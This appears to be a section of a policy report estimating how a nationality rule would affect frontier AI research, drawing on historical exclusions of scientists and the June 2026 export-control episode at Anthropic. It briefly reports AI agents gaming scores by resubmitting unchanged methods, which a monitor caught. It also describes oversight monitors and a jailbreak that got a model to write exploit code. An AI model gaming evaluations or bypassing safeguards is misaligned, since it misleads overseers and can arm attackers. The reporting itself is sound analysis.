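METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the general picture, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

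How automation affects the talent lost to a nationality rule depends on whether AI adds to the human workforce or multiplies it. Suppose first that AI agents work independently and do as much as another 100 researchers. Losing 43 of the 100 human researchers then removes 43 of 200 units of labour, or 22%. If the agents do as much as 900 researchers, the loss is only 4%.

Now suppose each researcher directs a team of agents and gets ten times as much done. A project that loses 43% of its people also loses their direction of the agents, so its labour still falls by 43%, but the amount of research lost is ten times as large.

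Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the multiplying case better. METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The index allows a rough estimate of how much automation could already reduce the loss. If the 26% of work at AL4 needed no people, and the rest shrank in proportion to headcount, the citizens-only rule would reduce output by 32% instead of 43%. This overstates how much automation would help, because by definition a person supervises every AL4 task.

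### Human judgement as the scarce input

Automation could also make the remaining people more valuable. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that people still have the advantage in research taste and judgement, which includes choosing the problems that matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. A project in that position would have plenty of agents and too few people to direct them. Its output would be almost proportional to the number of people with good judgement, so λ would move towards 1 and the output lost under a citizens-only rule would rise from 25% towards 43%.

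How long this advantage will last is uncertain. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a member of staff had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the AI or the person had made the better suggestion. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose sessions in which the person had made a poor decision, the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but it does show that models are quickly getting better at choosing the next step, the skill that is supposed to keep people necessary.

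If good judgement belongs mainly to senior staff, automation changes which rule does the most harm and when. In the short run, a citizens-only rule might do less harm, because AI would do the work of the junior researchers the rule excluded, and many of the senior ones would already be citizens. In the longer run, the project would run short of people with good judgement, because the excluded juniors would have become its senior staff. It would avoid this shortage only if AI acquired the same judgement before the current senior staff retired.

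### Automated alignment research

Alignment research has the most direct evidence on whether human direction still helps. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery of the user. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on public tests and tried again. Separate software kept the agents from seeing the test questions.

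For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

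On tasks like these, a project that lost half of its alignment staff could probably make up the lost work with agents at little expense. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which did well by luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

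The harder limit is that agents need a score to improve. Their method cannot work on a fault that nobody has noticed, or one that appears only in a model more capable than any yet built. Chen and colleagues also note that serious faults may show up only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

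An earlier experiment that Anthropic describes has a similar limit. Agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. This took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

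Someone also has to catch agents when they cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. A monitoring model caught these attempts, and none of the cheating produced a reported result. Across a whole company, people see only a tiny share of what agents do. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 reached a human.

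A project with a citizens-only rule could easily staff a small team to read 50 transcripts a week. It is harder to decide what the monitors should look for and to recognise when they have missed something, which calls for a few people who understand the models very well. Headcount estimates are little help in predicting whether those people would be citizens.

A nationality rule would therefore set alignment research back least where researchers already have good tests, and most where they do not yet know what to test for. Automation widens that difference, because agents speed up the work that is easy to score and leave the rest to people. If capability research speeds up in the same way, those people will also have less time to solve their problems. METR estimates that six months of research at Anthropic brings about as much progress as eleven months did before October 2025. If a rule cut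 a project's alignment work by a quarter for those six months, the project would lose a month and a half of that work, and in that much time its models would advance as far as they used to in nearly three months.

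## What did earlier exclusions of foreign scientists cost?

Counting the people a nationality rule would remove leaves out its effects on those who stay. Over the past century, governments have dismissed scientists, closed borders to them and frightened some into leaving, and economists have measured what happened to research afterwards. The clearest losses were among students who lost good supervisors and in fields where foreigners had been prominent. Some of these losses took years to appear and decades to fade. But when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States in the 1990s, they displaced some Americans because the number of jobs was limited. This suggests that other people would take over some of the work of excluded foreign researchers.

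### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 1,111 researchers, about 15% of their academic staff. Most were Germans, not foreigners, and the dismissals were an early step in a persecution that killed some of them. Economists study the case because the government dismissed people for their ancestry and politics, regardless of the quality of their research. So if a department declined after 1933, the dismissals are a more likely cause than an existing weakness.

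Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied mathematics, where the government dismissed 41 professors in 1933 and 1934, or 18.3% of the total. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. Waldinger followed everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938 throughout their careers. He compared students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that didn't, before and after the dismissals. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. A fall of one standard deviation in quality reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11.

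Established professors fared better than doctoral students. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that losing even very distinguished colleagues in the same department did not reduce the output of physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. Another version of the study, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of their co-authors did matter. Professors could draw on a network beyond their university, which doctoral students did not yet have.

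The departments took a long time to recover. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss persisted. The effect of losing 10% of its physical facilities was a quarter as large and faded. Dismissing star scientists did the most damage because they attract other successful scientists. A department could therefore decline for decades, even though its remaining professors worked as well as before, because it could no longer hire people as good as those it had lost. In mathematics, universities could not fill most of the vacant posts immediately, and the affected departments were still weaker in 1938, when Waldinger's data on students end.

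The comparison between people and buildings probably does not apply to a frontier AI project, where computing power matters far more than laboratories did in the 1930s. The results for students transfer more easily, because junior researchers at a company also learn from senior ones. Waldinger argues that German mathematics was organised much like a strong research community today, with similar journals, conferences and recommendation letters.

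### The American quotas of the 1920s

Congress limited immigration by nationality in 1921 and tightened the limits in 1924. The 1924 law set each country's annual quota at 2% of the number of its natives counted in the United States in the 1890 census. Congress chose 1890 because most Eastern and Southern Europeans had arrived later. Immigration from Italy fell by more than 90%, and from Britain and Ireland by 19%. The law mainly targeted unskilled workers and exempted professors and students. It stayed in force until 1965.

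*Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) uses a 1956 directory of 82,094 scientists in the United States and Canada to track the arrival of scientists from Eastern and Southern Europe. Before 1924, about as many came from there as from Northern and Western Europe. After 1924, arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe fell while those from Northern and Western Europe kept growing. If the earlier ratio had continued, 1,164 more scientists from Eastern and Southern Europe would have been working in the United States by 1956, a shortfall of more than a third of the expected number. (An earlier version, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San, 2019), estimated 1,170.) The estimate may be somewhat high because the comparison group includes Germans who fled the Nazis, though Eastern Europeans also had strong reasons to flee.

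The law exempted students and professors, yet they made up about two-thirds of the missing scientists, an estimated 670 and 122 people respectively. Moser and colleagues suggest that the quotas discouraged them by signaling that their nationality was unwelcome. In Germany, the 1933 law initially spared Jewish professors who had held their posts since 1914 or had fought at the front, but many left anyway, and the government withdrew the exemption in 1935. Both cases suggest that a frontier project would still lose some exceptional foreigners even if it offered them waivers. The quotas had much less effect on scientists already settled in the United States. Of the Eastern and Southern Europeans listed there in the 1921 directory, 95% stayed for the rest of their lives.

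Moser and colleagues divided the physical sciences into 646 fields by the keywords of published papers. Scientists based in Eastern or Southern Europe had been active in 332 of them before the quotas. In those fields, patenting by the American scientists in the directory rose from about 165 patents a year before 1925 to 847 a year between 1925 and 1954. In the other fields, it rose from 188 to 1,784. After adjusting for differences between fields and years, Moser and colleagues estimate that the quotas reduced American scientists' patenting in the fields with European ties by 29%.

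The gap first became clear in 1930–32, at least six years after the stricter law. It was widest, at 38%, in 1948–50 and remained detectable until 1953. A government reviewing the policy after four or five years could easily have concluded that it had not harmed science.

The absent scientists would have filed only about 6% of the missing patents themselves. US-born scientists would have filed most of the rest. Fewer people went into the affected fields, and those who did produced less. Even scientists who worked in these fields before 1924 patented 10% less than their counterparts in other fields. Moser and colleagues think lost collaboration is one reason, and give the example of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whom the United States refused to readmit from 1954 until 1963. American scientists made up 60% of his new co-authors before his exclusion, but only 24% during it.

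The estimates imply surprisingly large spillovers, with about 15 other patents going unfiled for every patent that a missing scientist would have filed. Waldinger, by contrast, found no effect on colleagues in the same department. Part of this difference may come from the method of comparing fields, which counts it as a loss when an American chemist moves from an affected field to an unaffected one, though the country still has the chemist's work. The quotas may also have reduced invention by making labour scarce. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) argue that this gave inventors less reason to invent, because many inventions of the time paid off only in large workforces. This would explain part of the gap between fields if the affected fields served industries that employed many immigrants.

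Moser and colleagues also checked Canada, which had no quota law, and found no significant fall in patenting in the exposed fields. This helps rule out a decline in these fields everywhere. But the test is weak because the directory included only about 2,600 scientists in Canada, and because Canada also turned away most of the Jewish refugees who sought entry in the 1930s. The evidence that the quotas damaged American science is therefore stronger than the evidence that the loss was 29%.

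Estimates for the whole economy are smaller. *Immigration, Innovation, and the Geography of Growth* (Arkolakis, Lee and Peters, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate that American income per person would have been 1.7% higher in 2000 without the restrictions of the 1920s. That figure covers immigrants of every occupation. *Immigration Restrictions and Natives' Intergenerational Mobility* (Feigenbaum, Hung and colleagues, 2026) found that white American men who grew up more exposed to the quotas earned less as adults, partly because migrants from unrestricted countries did not fully replace the immigrants the law kept out.

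The United States also gained from scientists it admitted. More than 133,000 German Jewish immigrants had found refuge there by 1944, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Immigrants Drive Entrepreneurship and Innovation*. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied the chemists among them in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés mostly did this by drawing new researchers into their fields, and did little to raise the output of inventors already there. This fits Waldinger's finding that star scientists matter most for recruitment.

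### Soviet mathematicians in America

The best evidence that others can replace foreign researchers comes from the opposite of an exclusion, a sudden arrival of foreign scientists. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different subjects from Americans. For every American paper in the same subject, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations in the late 1980s but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, including 336 who settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose subjects did not.

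They used each American's publication record up to 1991 to predict how many papers he or she would publish between 1992 and 1999. The table compares these predictions with the actual numbers.

| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Americans in the middle | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
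| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – |
| Americans and émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

The Americans whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' published about a fifth fewer papers than expected. The émigrés' own papers made up for much of the total shortfall, and the remaining gap of 236 papers could be due to chance. Americans in the affected subjects also became less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper, and the weaker ones became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing.

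Between 1992 and 2008, the émigrés published on average 20 more papers each than American mathematicians did. Total output still did not rise because the number of jobs hardly changed, so a department that hired a Soviet mathematician usually did so instead of hiring someone else. The leading 82 American departments employed 3,740 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 3,613 four years later. Of the Americans who earned mathematics doctorates in 1991, 12% were unemployed, which the American Mathematical Society attributed partly to competition from recent immigrants.

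Displacement is less clear over a longer period. Borjas and Doran made a second prediction for 1992 to 2008 with a different method, and found that Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than expected. With the émigrés included, the total was 284 papers above the prediction. Both differences were within the margin of error. They caution that counts of papers and citations cannot show whether mathematics gained. Nobody can observe the proofs that displaced Americans would have written, and one of those might have led to something more important.

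The Soviet arrivals also brought knowledge that Americans lacked. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years until a Soviet visitor helped him with it. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Students supervised by the émigrés did better than other students at the same universities, but their gains were smaller than the losses among students whose American supervisors competed with the newcomers.

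### Why the quota and Soviet results differ

The 1,164 scientists missing because of the quotas were equivalent to about 1.5% of the scientists in the United States in 1956, and the 336 Soviet émigrés were 1.5% of active American mathematicians. Yet Moser and colleagues found a large loss that lasted for decades, while Borjas and Doran found almost no change in total output.

The job market is one likely reason the two studies differ. In the 1990s many trained mathematicians were competing for a fixed number of posts, so each arrival pushed someone out. Between the 1920s and the 1950s American science was expanding, so excluding a foreign physicist did not necessarily open a post for an American. The Soviet émigrés also arrived fully trained, while the quotas mostly kept out people who would have come as students, worked in American laboratories and trained others. The studies also measure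 different things, since Borjas and Doran count papers across a whole discipline while Moser and colleagues compare patents between fields.

A frontier AI project resembles both cases. Its workforce is growing, as science was in the mid-century. But computing power limits how many experiments its staff can run, and many more people want to work there than it can hire. If a citizens-only rule removed 43 of every 100 researchers and the project filled every post with Americans who were 80% as productive, its capacity would fall only to about 91% of its original level. The universities and companies those Americans left would bear the rest of the loss. Replacing researchers would also be harder if every frontier company followed the same rule, because they would all compete for the same citizens.

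### Investigations after 2018

In the most recent American case, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of investigations into economic espionage and undisclosed links with China, from 2018 to 2022. Around 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, also began asking universities about grant holders with foreign ties. No law barred scientists by nationality, and most of the researchers who were worried by these measures faced no charges.

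*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) analysed the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The gap was larger when Jia and colleagues took the papers' influence into account, and was widest in fields with more NIH money and more Chinese collaboration. Comparing the two groups makes it less likely that a general change in international science explains the result, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of the pandemic, which also disrupted joint work with China from 2020.

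Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now preferred not to apply for them. The scientists most worried about the investigations may have been more likely to answer, and many who thought about leaving may stay. But publication records also showed a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China. These records cover all of science, so they don't show where today's AI researchers in particular are going.

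The investigations seem to have affected students more than established scientists. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, estimated that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did come became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names, a method that misclassifies some people and doesn't identify their citizenship.

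These figures suggest that an AI project could lose more researchers and more of their work than it intends, even under a rule that exempts green-card holders or naturalised citizens. Together, the first two effects would reduce the number of Chinese students who enter American doctoral programmes and stay by about 19% (1 − 0.84 × 0.96). If about 35 of every 100 recruits are of Chinese origin, the United States would lose about seven of every 100. The drop in productivity would matter much less. A ban on Chinese nationals would leave about 12 naturalised researchers of Chinese origin in a group that started with 100. If each became 6% less productive, the project would lose less than the work of one person. But a ban by nationality is harsher than an investigation, so its effects could be larger.

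### Refugee physicists and the atomic bomb

In one famous case, Britain benefited by accident from excluding foreign scientists. At the start of the Second World War, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were at the University of Birmingham, where their department was developing a new radar transmitter. Frisch was an Austrian who had lost his post in Hamburg when the Nazis took power, and Peierls was born in Germany. British security rules kept both off the radar work because they came from enemy countries. That left them free to think about uranium, which seemed unlikely to affect the war.

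In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a memorandum arguing that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily. Earlier estimates had run to tons. The true amount is tens of kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. The British government set up a committee to study the idea, and its 1941 report helped persuade the United States to build one. Officials at first kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee, again because of their origins.

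Frisch and Peierls needed a good deal of luck to do more important work after Britain excluded them from radar research, though the usual lesson drawn from their case is that excluded scientists may do so. An important problem happened to be open to them, they stayed in Britain, and they took their answer to the British government. Someone excluded from an American AI project might instead publish an important idea or take it to a competitor. If Britain had applied its radar rules to uranium research in 1940, it would have lost the Frisch–Peierls memorandum altogether.

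The Manhattan Project relied heavily on émigrés. In 1940 Army investigators advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work. Fermi, an Italian citizen, was legally an enemy alien until October 1942. That December his team in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He did not become an American citizen until 1944, so a strict citizens-only rule would have excluded him from that work.

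The same citizenship rule would have admitted others, because they had already naturalised. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, became a citizen in 1941, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who was among those the Nazis dismissed, did so in 1937. Frisch joined the British team at Los Alamos only after Britain rushed through his naturalisation in 1943. The citizenship requirement did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen on the same team, from passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Nobody can say how much later the bomb would have come without the émigrés, but the project had few people at the level of Fermi or Bethe and little prospect of replacing them in time.

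### Which fields would recover fastest?

The historical cases suggest that recovery depends on how many people can do the excluded researchers' work and how long it takes to train more. Mathematics in the 1990s had many qualified applicants waiting for jobs, so losing a few hundred people would probably have had little lasting effect on its output. Much of the engineering and experimental work in a frontier project is closer to this case. An exclusion rule would still disrupt that work for months, and the replacements might be less able, but the project could find candidates at other employers and among new graduates.

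Alignment research is closer to German mathematics in 1933. Waldinger's figures imply that Germany had about 224 mathematics professors. The informal count found about 600 technical AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025. At the count's steady growth rate of 21% a year, about 230 of them (39%) would have been in the field for more than five years. The count may miss many people, and not everyone with five years' experience can supervise others, so the two groups are only roughly similar in size. But both are small enough that losing a few dozen people would matter.

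Among these experienced researchers based in the United States, about 25% would not yet be citizens if relatively few come from China and India, and 38% if their origins match those of other AI researchers. Both estimates assume that the researchers have worked in the country for between 5 and 15 years, spread evenly, and face the waiting times of the earlier middle case. German mathematics lost 18% of its professors, and the effects on doctoral students lasted for at least the five years that Waldinger could study.

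The share would be lower for a US-persons rule, because most foreigners with more than five years in the country would have green cards. The main exceptions would be Indian citizens in long green card queues. A ban on Chinese nationals would remove about 9% of the experienced group if few of them are from China, or about 21% if their origins match those of the wider field. The damage from either rule would depend on whether it removed the people who led teams.

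Senior alignment researchers are already scarce, so a project that lost several would have to promote its own juniors early or hire senior staff from other safety groups, which would then have fewer people to train newcomers. The German evidence suggests that junior researchers would also suffer, because students whose departments had lost their best professors were still less successful decades later. Moser and colleagues also found that a decline of this kind can take years to show up in a field's output.

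## What happened when foreign nationals were barred from two frontier models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's two newest models. According to the National Law Review, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The requirement lasted 18 days and is the closest case at a frontier AI company to the earlier exclusions, which lasted for years. While it was in force, Anthropic was under something close to the US-persons rule, though the order restricted access to the models, not employment.

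### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to send either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable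 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and those institutions from the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

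| | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Mythos 5 | Open | Licence needed | Open | Open |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Fable 5 | Open | Licence needed | Licence needed | Open |
| General public, Fable 5 | Open | Switched off | Switched off | Open |

The bar on foreign staff using Mythos 5 therefore lasted 14 days rather than 18. For the last four days of the episode, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but needed a licence for the one with more. This suggests that Anthropic's employees were not the government's main worry.

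### "Foreign national" or "foreign person"?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order covered "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick's letter, like most of the legal commentary, used "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Chinese or Canadian citizen with a green card is not a foreign person in export law, though they are a foreign national in everyday English.

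In the middle estimate for frontier companies' US offices, 48 of every 100 research staff are not US citizens, but only 21 are foreign persons in the legal sense. The letter required no licence for the other 27, nearly all green-card holders, but Anthropic's wording would have covered them. It is unclear which definition the company used when it cut off its own staff.

The letter was also broader than the term "foreign person" suggests. It required a licence for any destination abroad, so it appears to have covered an American employee working in London. It made no exception for citizens of allied countries, so a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco needed the same licence as a Chinese colleague.

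Lutnick's second letter exempted "foreign national employees". The looser term does no harm in an exemption, because it includes every employee whose nationality had meant they needed a licence.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the reason was another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, and when that failed they turned to export controls. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

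Anthropic later identified the other company as Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

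These tests come from Anthropic, which wanted the model restored, and officials described the dispute differently. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand source, reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

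Whichever account is right, the dispute was about what users could make the model do. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a nationality rule fit the problem poorly. The government probably used one because export law, which applies to foreign destinations and foreign persons, was the quickest power available. Its executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation on new models. In the settlement, Anthropic promised earlier government access to new models, faster sharing of information about jailbreaks, joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these commitments concerned the nationality or vetting of its employees.

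The Defense Department had raised concerns about Anthropic's foreign staff in March 2026, three months before the order. In a declaration defending the department against a lawsuit by Anthropic, summarised in Shopifreaks' *Pentagon flags Anthropic's foreign workforce as a national security risk* (2026), Undersecretary Emil Michael argued that employing foreign nationals, including people from China, increased the risk from adversaries because China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese citizens to assist state intelligence work. His argument supports restricting foreign staff, but it predates Lutnick's letter, so it does not show that the Pentagon backed the June order. Michael also said that other AI companies offset the same risk through trustworthy leadership and responsible behaviour towards the department. If so, the risk depends on how a company is run as well as on its employees'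 citizenship, which favours judging companies and individuals over a nationality rule.

### Doubts about the order's legality

Commerce relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

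These objections are stronger for customers, who get answers from the model without seeing its weights, than for staff. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving an employee access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. A court could therefore have struck down the order for Anthropic's customers and still left foreign researchers barred from the weights, though perhaps not from asking the model questions.

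Four House members, two from each party, also asked whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

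### Effects on research and safety work

There appears to be no public account of how the order affected Anthropic's research. The company has not said how many employees lost access, whether its American staff kept using the models internally, whether it applied for individual licences or whether any project stopped. Nearly a week after the letter, many workers still had little idea why the restrictions existed, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

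The likely damage depends on what a researcher used the models for. An engineer who wrote code with Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 and lose some speed. A researcher whose job was to test Fable 5 for deception had no substitute, because Fable 5 was the subject of the research. Losing access is therefore likely to be worse for alignment researchers and the security staff who test safeguards than for most of their colleagues.

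Some safety work continued, because Anthropic trained its new classifier during the shutdown. Checking a classifier normally means running the model it protects, which foreign staff could not do with Fable 5 without a licence. Either Americans and green-card holders did that part of the work, or the government made an arrangement that neither side has disclosed. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

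The order also affected safety testers outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but after 12 June its staff in London would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had kept the model available. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their software were still waiting for access on 30 June, when Anthropic said it was working with the government to include them.

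### Proposals to bar foreign staff at every lab

Other companies worried that they would be next. After the letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a Slack message that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI attributes this to The Information, which also reported that industry pushback had kept a general bar on foreign staff out of the 2 June executive order. These accounts rest on unnamed officials and an internal message. They show that some officials discussed a general bar, but not how seriously the administration considered it.

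Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that applying the same rule to every lab could make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and perhaps even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Losing foreign customers could well make them unprofitable. A general rule would be expensive, but a company could still legally train models under it, because in the middle estimate 79 of every 100 US-based research staff would need no licence, and the company could apply for licences for the rest.

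About a week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had taken a different approach in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which offered willing AI companies help with vetting their staff. Just Security argues that this help could solve a problem for the labs, most of which are headquartered in California. State law there requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate to tell the candidate its scope and let them ask for the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company cannot safely share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

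A government agency that helped with vetting could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. But a researcher the agency wrongly rejected might never learn why. It is unclear whether any agency has yet vetted a lab's staff under the memorandum.

The Commerce Department addressed remote access again on 15 November 2026, with a rule covering advanced chips and servers that foreign companies use through data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule extends existing chip controls, which depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It is aimed at customers such as a Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia,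 not at a Chinese engineer at a lab in San Francisco. It therefore does not settle whether the government may bar a lab's foreign staff from the lab's models. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also kept that option open by reserving the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

### What 18 days can show about a lasting rule

The direct loss of research was probably too small to measure. Foreign staff lost Mythos 5 for about ten working days, or 4% of a 250-day working year. If 21% of the research staff were foreign persons and losing the model halved their output, the company lost about 0.4% of a year's research labour (0.21 × 0.5 × 0.04). Halving is a guess, though it matches what Anthropic's staff later told METR about the gain from their newest internal model over an earlier one. METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic has too wide a margin of error to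 show a change of 0.4%. On the same assumptions, a permanent bar would remove about 10% of research labour every year.

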